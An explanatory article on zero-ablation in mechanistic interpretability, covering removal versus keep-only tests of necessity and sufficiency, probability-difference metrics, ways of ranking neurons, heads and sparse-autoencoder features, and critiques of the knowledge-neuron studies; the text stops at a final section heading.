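# Zero-ablation and the probability-difference metric: testing whether a model component is necessary for a behaviour

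## What ablation tests, and how necessary differs from sufficient

Ablation tests what a part of a trained neural network contributes to the network's behaviour. A researcher picks a component, overwrites its activation (the number or numbers it produces on a given input) while the network runs, and compares the output with that of the intact network. In zero-ablation, the researcher replaces the activation with zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its outputs, use ablation mostly on transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

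In machine-learning papers, "ablation study" can also mean comparing a system with and without a new module to justify including it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this practice from disabling parts of a trained model to learn what they do. Zero-ablation as an interpretability method has only the second aim.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Heads and blocks do not replace the vector they receive. They compute updates and add them to it, so that the vector at any depth is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and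 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum after layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are what the heads and the MLP block of each layer have added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, mostly changes the weight of the contributions. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can delete one term and let the rest of the computation go ahead. The deletion does not stay local, however. Every later head and block takes the residual stream as its input, so their updates change as well.

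An attention head moves information between positions. It gives each position it can draw on a weight, forms a weighted average of what it extracts from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream. When a researcher zeroes a head, it adds nothing. An MLP block works on one position at a time and computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the activations of the block's neurons. Each neuron has its own column in W₂, and its activation multiplies that column. A neuron with activation 3 adds three times its column to the stream, and a neuron at zero adds nothing.

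Many neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated, which makes single neurons awkward units of study. A sparse autoencoder offers a way round this. It is a small extra network that learns to re-express the activations at one place in the model. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and a feature often responds to something a person can name. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its entry to zero before the decoder rebuilds the vector. Neurons, heads, MLP blocks and features all count as components, since a researcher can switch each one off separately.

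### From the residual stream to a probability

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

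$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If one head contributes 2 to the first token's logit of 3, setting that head's output to zero and changing nothing else makes the logits 1, 1 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to about 0.42. The probability difference is the intact model's probability for the target token minus the ablated model's, so with the first token as the target it is also about 0.42. Because the softmax denominator includes every logit, an ablation can also lower the target's probability by raising a rival's logit, even if the target's own logit stays the same.

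### The removal test and the keep-only test

Suppose a researcher ranks a model's neurons by their importance for some behaviour and picks the top fifty. In a removal test, the researcher zeroes those fifty and leaves all the others running. If the behaviour disappears, the fifty are necessary for it. In a keep-only test, the researcher zeroes all the others and leaves the fifty running. If the behaviour survives, the fifty are sufficient for it. The components left running in a keep-only test form the kept set, which much of the literature calls a circuit.

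Zeroing everything except the top components therefore tests whether those components are sufficient. Write-ups often present a pass as evidence that the components are necessary, but the experiment can't show this because it never removes them. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model of protein sequences, uses the correct label. It zeroes everything outside a proposed circuit, calls this a sufficiency test, and describes it as the inverse of ablation for necessity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a related mistake in work on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers find that intervening on a set of components changes a behaviour, then call the set "the mechanism", although other pathways might also be able to produce the behaviour.

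Both tests yield a number. With M standing for any measure of how well the model shows the behaviour, such as the probability of the target token, Barez and colleagues score a set of components S as follows:

$$\mathrm{Necessity}(S) = 1 - \frac{M(S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{intact})} \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}(S) = \frac{M(\text{all but } S\ \text{ablated})}{M(\text{intact})}$$

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran both tests on the same neurons in a small five-layer language model they had trained on children's stories. Given the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the intact model put a probability of 0.98 on "eat". They searched for a small set of neurons behind this prediction and found eleven, out of about 41,000. When they set every neuron outside the eleven to zero, the model kept 95% of its original probability, or about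 0.93. When they set only the eleven to zero, it kept 20%, or about 0.20. The eleven neurons were therefore nearly sufficient for the prediction, with a score of 0.95, and largely but not wholly necessary, with a score of 0.8.

Two facts about the set-up make the 0.95 less impressive. The model has a gate that lets only eight neurons per layer fire at a time, so most of the neurons the researchers set to zero were already at zero. They also zeroed only neurons and left the attention heads working, so the eleven neurons are sufficient with the help of those heads.

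Korznikov and colleagues call the 0.95 faithfulness and the 0.20 completeness. Faithfulness is how closely the model reproduces its intact output when it runs on the kept set alone. Completeness is how far the behaviour collapses when the kept set is removed, and on their scale lower is better, with zero as the ideal. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, high completeness is good and means that the chosen components account for most of the behaviour. They also note that researchers often call a circuit faithful only if it is both necessary and sufficient. Because the same word can stand for opposite scales, comparing scores from two papers requires checking their formulas.

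### AND gates and OR gates

A set of components that passes a test of necessity may fail a test of sufficiency, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show why in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, using an imaginary circuit of three components, A, B and C. Only C connects to the output, and it takes its input from A and B. In the AND version, C switches on only if A and B are both on. In the OR version, either of them is enough.

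The experiments patch activations between two prompts, a clean one on which the model shows the behaviour and a corrupted one on which it does not. Noising means copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising means copying clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores it. In the AND circuit, noising any one of A, B and C breaks the behaviour, so noising finds all three. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, and denoising B alone fails for the same reason, so denoising finds only C. In the OR circuit, noising A alone does not break the behaviour, because B still carries the signal, and the same is true of noising B alone, so noising one component at a time finds only C. Denoising any one of the three restores the behaviour, so denoising finds them all.

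The removal test is noising with zeros in place of the corrupted activations, and if zero amounts to "off" for these components, the results carry over unchanged. The keep-only test is more demanding than denoising. A researcher who denoises A lets C compute its value from the restored A. A researcher who keeps only A has zeroed C along with everything else, so the signal never reaches the output, even in the OR circuit. Keeping only C fails too, because C now receives nothing from A or B, whereas denoising C pastes in the value it had on the clean prompt. For the two circuits, the outcomes under zero-ablation are these:

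| Intervention | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero A | behaviour lost | behaviour survives |
| Zero C | behaviour lost | behaviour lost |
| Zero A and B together | behaviour lost | behaviour lost |
| Keep only C | behaviour lost | behaviour lost |
| Keep only A and C | behaviour lost | behaviour survives |
| Keep A, B and C | behaviour survives | behaviour survives |

B behaves exactly as A does. In the AND circuit, A is necessary, but A and C together are not sufficient. A and C together are sufficient in the OR circuit, even though A is not necessary there. So neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

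The table also shows why the results of ablating components in groups are easy to misread. In the OR circuit, zeroing A and C together destroys the behaviour because C is necessary, even though A alone is dispensable. Similarly, if a model fails after a researcher removes fifty neurons at once, the fifty must include something that the model needed, but it may not have needed every one of them. A harmless removal also does not show that a component was idle. In the OR circuit, A carries the signal on every ordinary run, and removing it does no harm because B carries the signal too.

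Real transformers contain both arrangements. Heimersheim and Nanda's example of the AND case is a later attention head that depends on an earlier one. Their example of the OR case is a set of redundant heads that do the same work in parallel, some of which contribute more only when another head fails (a form of self-repair). *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern that looks like the AND case on a large scale. It ranks the connections between components by their importance for a task about animacy, in four language models of up to about four billion parameters. Ablating the top twenty connections by substituting activations from a corrupted prompt lowered the faithfulness score below 0.1 in every model. The sets of connections that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large and spread out, so a few connections were crucial to a behaviour that needed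 many more. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

### Where the tests came from

Ablation is modelled on lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from the deficit that follows damage to it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) draws this parallel explicitly.

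Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set the activations of more and more units in image classifiers to zero and plotted the remaining accuracy. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned from true ones. Responding selectively to one class of image did not make a unit important. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage done by removal was only 0.095. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy class by class and found that some single units mattered a good deal for particular classes, though for overall accuracy single units had only a small advantage over random directions. A unit can be necessary for recognising one kind of object and barely affect average accuracy,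 so a claim of necessity has to specify the behaviour.

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) took the method and its name from neuroscience. One of their networks, a digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, had an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one unit from the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing units in pairs lowered accuracy by more than the two single removals added together. We would expect this if some units held the same information, as A and B do in the OR circuit.

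Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the method to attention heads and ran an early form of each test. They used BERT, a language model tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per attention layer. They first zeroed the heads one at a time in the translation model's encoder, which processes the English sentence. Only 8 of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and 4 of those improved the translations. Next they zeroed all the heads in a layer except the best one. This did not significantly reduce BERT's performance in any layer. It did little harm in most layers of the translation model, but in the last of the layers that connect the French output to the English input, it cut the model's score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by more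 than 13 points from 36.

Although most heads could be removed individually, the models still needed most of them to perform well. When Michel and colleagues cut one layer down to a single head, they left the other layers intact, so that head was sufficient only with the rest of the model around it. When they removed heads from the whole model, starting with the least important, they could take out about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance noticeably suffered. Beyond that, it dropped sharply.

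The practice of scoring a removal as a difference in probability comes from research on input words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark for models that point to the words behind their decisions, such as the phrases that make a film review negative. To check that a model had relied on those words, DeYoung and colleagues deleted them and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, a score they called comprehensiveness. A second score, sufficiency, concerns whether the chosen words alone carry enough signal for the prediction. The two concepts come from Yu and others (2019), and the idea of deleting the words comes from Zaidan and others (2007). With neurons or heads in place of words, comprehensiveness becomes the removal test and sufficiency the keep-only test.

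### What "necessary" can mean

Michel and colleagues described a head whose removal did no harm as "redundant given the rest of the model". A finding that a component is necessary needs a similar qualification. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) states that necessity and sufficiency are relative to the interventions and contexts tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, likewise says that if zeroing a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the tested conditions, but another feature might compensate on different inputs.

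The inputs are one such condition. Michel and colleagues cautioned that their results held for specific and rather small test sets, and repeated the single-head removals on text from other domains. The effects on the old and new data had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most on one tended to matter most on the other. This is decent evidence that the important heads matter generally, but with a correlation of that size, many heads could still matter on one kind of text and not on another.

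The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the component's activation. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations carry the information that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing a component removes whatever part of this information it carried, and losing any of it could lower the probability of "Rome". Replacing the component's activation with one from the prompt "The Louvre is in" would change only the landmark. A component can therefore be necessary under zero-ablation without being involved in recalling where the Colosseum is.

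The effect of removing a component also depends on the rest of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treats necessity as a counterfactual claim (had this component been absent, the output on this input would have differed) and says such a claim must specify what stays fixed. An ordinary removal test fixes nothing downstream, so later components recompute their activations from the altered residual stream and may compensate for part of the loss or cause further damage. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if the effect of removing component A depends on whether component B is present, then importance is not a property of A alone.

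On the one prompt about Jack's hunger, setting eleven neurons to zero lowered the probability of "eat" from 0.98 to about 0.20, while all the other neurons and heads could still change in response. This finding is narrower than the claim that these neurons are necessary for predicting "eat".

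## Choosing the components and ranking them

A search selected the eleven neurons behind "eat", and a different search might have selected others. Before running either test, a researcher has to decide what kind of component to zero, how to rank the candidates, and which parts of the prompt and the network to leave alone.

### Heads, neurons or features

A language model has far more MLP neurons than attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each had between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A researcher can test a few hundred heads and blocks one at a time, but each does a lot, and Li and Subramani found that different tasks mostly used the same ones.

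In this literature, "neuron" can mean either an entry of σ(W₁h + b₁), as it does here, or an entry of the block's output after multiplication by W₂. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the components that make a model choose "are" over "is" after "The parents". In the small model Pythia-70M, about 100 sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of this behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 features and 50,000 neurons.

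*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of that gap to the second meaning of "neuron". σ acts on each entry separately, which somewhat favours a distinct signal in each one, and W₂ then mixes the entries. On the same grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from activations before W₂ were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from block outputs. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, making circuits of neurons as small as circuits of features.

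### What zeroing a feature removes

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation vector x into features and a remainder:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its decoder vector, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Setting feature j to zero and leaving everything else in place gives

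$$x' = x - f_j v_j$$

so zeroing a feature subtracts its activation times its decoder vector. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, writes the general case: multiplying a feature's activation by α adds (α − 1)fⱼvⱼ to x, and zero-ablation is the case α = 0.

The equation for x′ holds only if the researcher adds ε back. If the decoder's output replaces x, the model loses ε as well as the feature. This error can be large. Across public autoencoders for three small Pythia models, Li measured it at 6–22% of the variance in the activations. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks and colleagues (2024) reported 1–15% for their own autoencoders.

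Deleting the SAE errors can do more damage than these percentages suggest. Marks and colleagues found that deleting them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the score that any set of kept components could reach. Deleting them from attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on a replication in Gemma-2 2B, reports the same difference.

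The simple remedy in a removal test is to leave the error term ε in both runs, so that the difference between them reflects the feature alone. Marks and colleagues could eliminate the model's performance by ablating a few features with every error still in place, so the errors did not contain a usable copy of what those features supplied. A keep-only test has no equally clean solution, because keeping the errors lets through information that nobody has interpreted, and deleting them damages the model before the choice of features has any effect. Marks and colleagues treated each error as a component that could enter the kept set, and also plotted the scores with the errors removed.

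### Four ways to rank

Which components count as "the top fifty" depends on the ranking rule, and four rules are common. In the table, a is a component's activation and m is the measure of the behaviour, such as the target token's logit or probability. A single backward pass computes the slope of m with respect to every activation.

| Ranking | Score | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activation size | absolute value of a | one forward pass |
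| Direct contribution | a times the effect of one unit of activation on the target logit, by the direct route | one forward pass |
| Gradient attribution | a times the slope of m with respect to a | one forward pass and one backward pass |
| Measured effect | m in the intact model minus m with a set to zero | one forward pass per component, plus one for the intact model |

Activation size is the crudest of these, since a neuron can fire strongly and write something irrelevant to the target. Direct contribution takes account of what it writes. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, computes the contribution of component u to the logit of token t as

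$$\kappa_u = a_u \left\langle c_u,\ \frac{\gamma \odot (U_t - \bar{U})}{\rho} \right\rangle$$

The vector c_u is what the component adds to the residual stream per unit of activation (for a neuron, its column in W₂). U_t is the target's vector in the unembedding matrix, and Ū centres it. The factors γ and ρ reproduce the final layer normalisation, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The score measures only the component's direct effect on the output, so a head that acts entirely through later neurons scores near zero, however much the prediction depends on it.

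The scores also do not add up to the effect of removing the components together. When Oskin zeroed the 4, 16 or 64 highest contributors in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture, the target logit fell by only 42–50% of their summed contributions, because the remaining components changed their output.

Gradient attribution includes the indirect routes. Setting the activation a to zero changes it by −a, so if the metric m were linear in a, m would fall by a times the gradient of m with respect to a. Researchers call this method attribution patching. Using a replacement activation from a second prompt instead of zero takes one more forward pass.

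The straight-line assumption fails badly when a probability is close to 1. Suppose the target has only one alternative, leads it by 6 logits, and the whole lead comes from one component. Zeroing that component lowers the target's probability from 0.998 to 0.5, a fall of about 0.50. But the probability curve is almost flat at 0.998, so multiplying the activation by the slope predicts a fall of only 0.015, and the component would rank near the bottom even though the prediction depends entirely on it.

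Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several activations between zero and the actual value. In the example, ten evenly spaced points starting at zero give an estimate of 0.57. This takes more computation than using a single slope. Marks and colleagues used ten points and needed separate runs for components that depend on each other, so the computation also grows with the depth of the network. They found plain attribution patching accurate for most features, but its estimates were too low in the earliest parts of the model, where integrated gradients did much better. Hanna and Mueller (2024) also used integrated gradients in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, to find the features that determine how a model processes garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest the wrong grammatical structure. Relevance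 patching (RelP) instead treats the network's nonlinear steps as linear when computing the slope, and needs one backward pass. Arora and colleagues used it for their 200-neuron result and found it better than integrated gradients in almost every setting they tried.

Gradients are even less reliable for predicting how one feature affects another. Many autoencoders keep only the highest-scoring features at each position, 16 out of 32,768 in one public set for Pythia-70M. Li found that zeroing a single feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74–89% of cases, and a gradient computed beforehand misses every newly selected feature. Repeating the selection with the predicted scores cut the median error in the predicted feature activations from 0.739 to 0.121 of the true change. But it made predictions of the model's output worse on the one grammatical task Li tried,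 so a method that predicts feature activations well may still rank features badly by their effect on behaviour.

Measuring each component's effect directly avoids approximation. This takes 235 forward passes per prompt for the smallest count above, 234 heads and blocks, but hundreds of thousands for neurons. Features need fewer passes than their number suggests, because most have no effect on a given forward pass, as *AtP* (2024) notes. With 16 active features per position, a ten-token prompt requires 160 passes for each autoencoder.

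For neurons, a common compromise is to shortlist candidates with a fast estimate and measure only those directly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, did this to find the neurons that Llama models use for arithmetic. They took the top 2,000 neurons per layer by attribution patching, measured the effect of each by swapping in its activation from a corrupted prompt, and kept the top 200. This method misses neurons whose effects are badly underestimated by the gradient, because they never make the shortlist. Even exact measurement can miss a component that has a working backup, as in the OR circuit, because the component scores zero when a researcher removes it alone.

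### Signed and absolute contributions

Contributions to a logit can be negative, and how a researcher treats the sign can greatly change the apparent size of a circuit. Suppose two components contribute 6 and 4 to the target logit, a hundred others contribute 0.5 each, and another hundred contribute −0.5 each. The total is 10, which equals the contribution of the top two components. If the researcher uses absolute values instead, the total becomes 110, and reaching 90% of it takes 180 components.

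Oskin ran this comparison on 115 predictions of the GPT-2-style model, which has 46,080 components when each neuron and each channel of an attention head counts as one. With signs kept, the median prediction needed 53 components to reach 90% of its total. With the same attribution scores, the median was 11,974 when only positive contributions were counted against the positive total, and 23,971 when absolute values were used. Raising the threshold to 99% mattered far less, increasing the signed count by only 16–25% across five models.

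The count of 53 excludes thousands of other components that also push the target up, because others cancel their effects. Whether to exclude them depends on how the cancellation is interpreted. Oskin argues that it keeps the residual stream organised and is not a competing circuit. The sum alone cannot establish this, and testing whether the model can do without those components requires ablating them.

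Sign also affects what a removal test disrupts. Oskin removed the top components under three rankings and measured specificity, the fall in the target's logit divided by the average absolute change in the other logits. A high value means the removal lowered the target's logit more than it changed the others on average.

| Ranking | Specificity, top 4 removed | Specificity, top 16 removed | Specificity, top 64 removed |
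|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Ranking by absolute contribution does poorly because it selects components that were lowering the target's logit, and removing those can raise it. Ranking by activation size selects components whose removal changes logits across the whole vocabulary. The signed ranking has an advantage in this comparison because it sorts components by their contribution to the same logit that appears in the numerator. The comparison also leaves out rankings by gradient attribution and measured effect. It is still good evidence against using absolute contribution or activation size to choose which components to remove.

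Ranking components by the absolute value of their effects makes more sense when studying why a model favours one of two continuations over the other. Hanna and Mueller measured the probability of one reading of a sentence minus that of the other, and kept features with large effects in either direction because both readings were possible. If the kept set lacks the features that oppose the preferred reading, it can produce a stronger preference than the intact model and so score above 1.

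### How far the rankings agree

The choice between good ranking methods would hardly matter if they picked much the same components. Li and Subramani compared RelP with EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the slope over inputs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. For each method, on each of six tasks, they kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the prompts. They measured the overlap between the two methods' sets with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either.

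For the same task, the two methods' sets had an overlap of only 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks, and 0.16 for neurons. If the sets were the same size, they would share about 37% and 28% of their members, respectively. The two methods' scores for heads and blocks on the same prompt had a rank correlation of 0.36. The sets that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 for heads and blocks, so the choice of method changed the set more than the choice of task did.

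When two ranking methods select sets of components with little overlap, both methods may still be valid, because a model with redundant parts can have several sets that pass the same test. A result about "the top components" is therefore about the top components under one ranking method. The case for a conclusion is much stronger when two methods lead to it.

The ranking also depends on the prompts and on how their results are combined. With EAP-IG, components that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own set of heads and blocks, but only 3.9% of its set of neurons. A single list of top neurons for a task can therefore omit most of the neurons that rank highly on any one prompt. In their first stage, Naganna and colleagues ranked neurons by the mean effect plus one standard deviation. They intended to favour large and consistent effects,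 but adding the standard deviation rewards neurons whose effects vary.

### Positions and layers left running

A component produces an activation at every token position, and a researcher can zero it at all of them or only at some. Oskin zeroed components only at the position where the model predicts the next token. The rest of the sequence ran normally, so attention channels that were not zeroed could still read ordinary values from earlier words. A set of components that passes a keep-only test run this way is sufficient at that one position when the full model runs at all the others.

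The ranking also depends on how positions in the prompt are handled. When prompts follow a template, Marks and colleagues average a feature's effect separately at each position. Otherwise, they sum its effects across each prompt before averaging over prompts. Hanna and Mueller explain that scoring positions separately requires prompts of equal length with the same type of word at each position. They therefore ranked features on a small set of hand-adapted sentences, 24 for each grammatical structure. A later check on nearly 8,000 sentences of each of two types required them to locate only the verb and the final noun.

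Researchers often exempt the early layers from a keep-only test. Many features there detect a single word, and a word that occurs in only one prompt gives its detector a low average score. The detector is then left out of the kept set, and zeroing it stops information about the word from reaching the rest of the model. To prevent this, Hanna and Mueller kept every feature in the embedding and layer 0 of Pythia-70M, and in layers 0 to 2 of Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues used test prompts with different words from the prompts used for the ranking, and evaluated only the last two-thirds of each circuit.

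Naganna and colleagues kept much more of the model, including all attention heads and every MLP neuron below layer 16. They overwrote only later neurons outside the kept set, using average activations instead of zeros. They chose this range after training a simple classifier to read the answer from the residual stream; in Llama-3-8B, the classifier first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19. They therefore describe the neurons in the kept set as necessary and sufficient within the late-layer MLPs, with attention and the earlier layers intact.

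The zero point of their scale does not match that restriction. It is a model with every head and every MLP neuron overwritten, so the heads and early layers they left running can add to the score of the kept neurons. The kept neurons consistently beat random sets of the same size, which shows that they contribute something of their own. Running the model with the same heads and early layers intact but no late neurons kept would show how much of the score came from the parts left running.

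## Zeroing the top components: the removal test

Once a researcher has ranked a model's components, the removal test goes as follows:

1. Run the intact model M on a prompt and record p(M), the probability it gives the target token.
2. Set the k top-ranked components, Sₖ, to zero and run the model on the same prompt again. Every other component stays on and recomputes its activation.
3. Record the new probability and subtract it from the old one.
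4. Repeat for larger values of k, and average over many prompts.

The result is a curve of the probability difference against k:

$$\Delta(k) = p(M) - p(M \setminus S_k)$$

A negative value means the removal made the target more likely. The curve can also dip as k grows, because the next component on the list may have been lowering the target's probability.

The removal test should use different prompts from those used to rank the components, or the result will partly reflect quirks of the ranking prompts. Li and Subramani ranked components on 1,000 prompts per task and measured the damage from removing them on 200 others.

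With attention heads, the second step is easy to get wrong. Each head in a layer produces a vector. The attention block joins these vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, which mixes them into a single update to the residual stream. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its vector before this multiplication. Zeroing the corresponding slice of the block's output doesn't remove the head, because every head has already contributed to every slice. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared the two procedures on a copying task. The effects they gave for individual heads had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty procedure raises no error and still produces a list of "important" heads, so a reader of a published result should check which procedure the researchers used.

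### From input words to components

The subtraction in step 3 is the comprehensiveness score that DeYoung and colleagues defined for input words, applied to parts of the network. They write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that a model m gives its predicted class j on a text x, and r for the words that supposedly explain the prediction. Their two scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

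where x∖r is the text without those words. High comprehensiveness means that the words influenced the prediction. For sufficiency, a low score is the good one, since it means that the words alone give nearly the same probability as the whole text. (The sufficiency ratio of Barez and colleagues runs the other way.) For components, comprehensiveness is Δ(k), and sufficiency becomes p(M) − p(Sₖ), where p(Sₖ) is the target's probability when only the top k components run. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* keeps the name comprehensiveness for its removal of connections inside a model.

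For input words, a natural choice of k is the average number of words that human annotators marked in the same dataset, which is what DeYoung and colleagues used. Nobody can mark the right neurons by hand, so for components any single k is arbitrary and the whole curve is more informative. For cases without a natural k, DeYoung and colleagues also had a score that averages the drops after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

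They also reported the averaged score for words ranked in random order. On a fact-checking task, comprehensiveness was 0.037 when words were ranked by the model's attention weights, 0.034 when they were ranked randomly, and 0.212 when they were ranked by LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by perturbing the text. The attention score was so close to the random one that it was almost no evidence for the attention ranking, though it would have looked like weak evidence without the random score for comparison.

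### Knowledge neurons

In the best-known early removal test on neurons, *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for the neurons that BERT uses to fill in facts in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They used 27,738 facts, each worded several ways. For every prompt, they scored the MLP neurons by integrated gradients and kept those with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the same fact, adjusting the required share until facts had between two and five neurons on average. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864 in the model.

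Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose about four neurons per fact by activation size, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.47%. These changes are relative, so a 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), a later study of facts in Gemma models, also divides the drop by the intact model's probability.

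The comparison neurons were a weak baseline, however. Their average activation was almost as high on random text (2.24) as on text containing the fact's two names (2.47), and nearly half of those chosen for one fact were also chosen for a fact about a different relation. Neurons this unspecific are unlikely to hold a particular fact, so the contrast mainly shows that integrated gradients rank neurons better than activation size does.

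The selection rule also made a drop likely. Write p(u) for the probability of the correct answer when one neuron's activation is u and everything else is as usual. For a neuron whose normal activation is a, the score that Dai and colleagues define is

$$a\int_0^1 p'(\alpha a)\,d\alpha = p(a) - p(0)$$

The right-hand side is the fall in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. The neurons were chosen because removing each one individually would lower the probability the most, so it is unsurprising that removing them together also lowered it. The size of the effect is still informative, since so few neurons produced it.

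A second experiment gives better evidence. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that recurred most often across its facts and set their columns in W₂ to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing their activations. They then measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Removing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity by 107% on facts about places of birth and by 1% on other relations. For places of work, the increases were 141% and 10%. This comparison is a check that the damage was mostly limited to the targeted relation. They used random neurons as a control only in a third experiment, on rewriting facts. Editing the knowledge neurons changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases, and editing the same number of random neurons changed it in 4.7%.

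Later criticism has focused more on the word "knowledge" than on these numbers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar, using sentence pairs that differ only in whether a word such as "that" or "those" agrees with its noun. The search found a neuron for the singular and one for the plural as readily as it finds neurons for facts. Zeroing the plural neuron made "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, because that word appears more often with plural nouns, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of which words go together rather than knowledge.

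They also found that suppressing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice between the two forms. On four sets of sentence pairs, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, they cite results by Yao and others in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Despite this criticism, the probability drops that Dai and colleagues measured still hold, but they show only that removing these neurons makes the answer less likely, not that the neurons store the fact. A neuron that merely favours words of the right kind would also pass the test.

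Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed instead, in *Knowledge Localization*, that the neurons belong to a particular wording of the question rather than to the fact. They compared the neurons found for different wordings of each fact. For 77% of the facts in Llama 3 8B, all three search methods found neurons that overlapped little between wordings. For facts of this kind, zeroing the weights of one wording's neurons scored 0.34 for erasing the answer to that wording and 0.04 for erasing it under other wordings. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings together raised the second score to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. A removal test on a single wording can therefore find neurons that are necessary for answering that wording but barely matter for answering other wordings of the same question.

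### Why a drop needs a control

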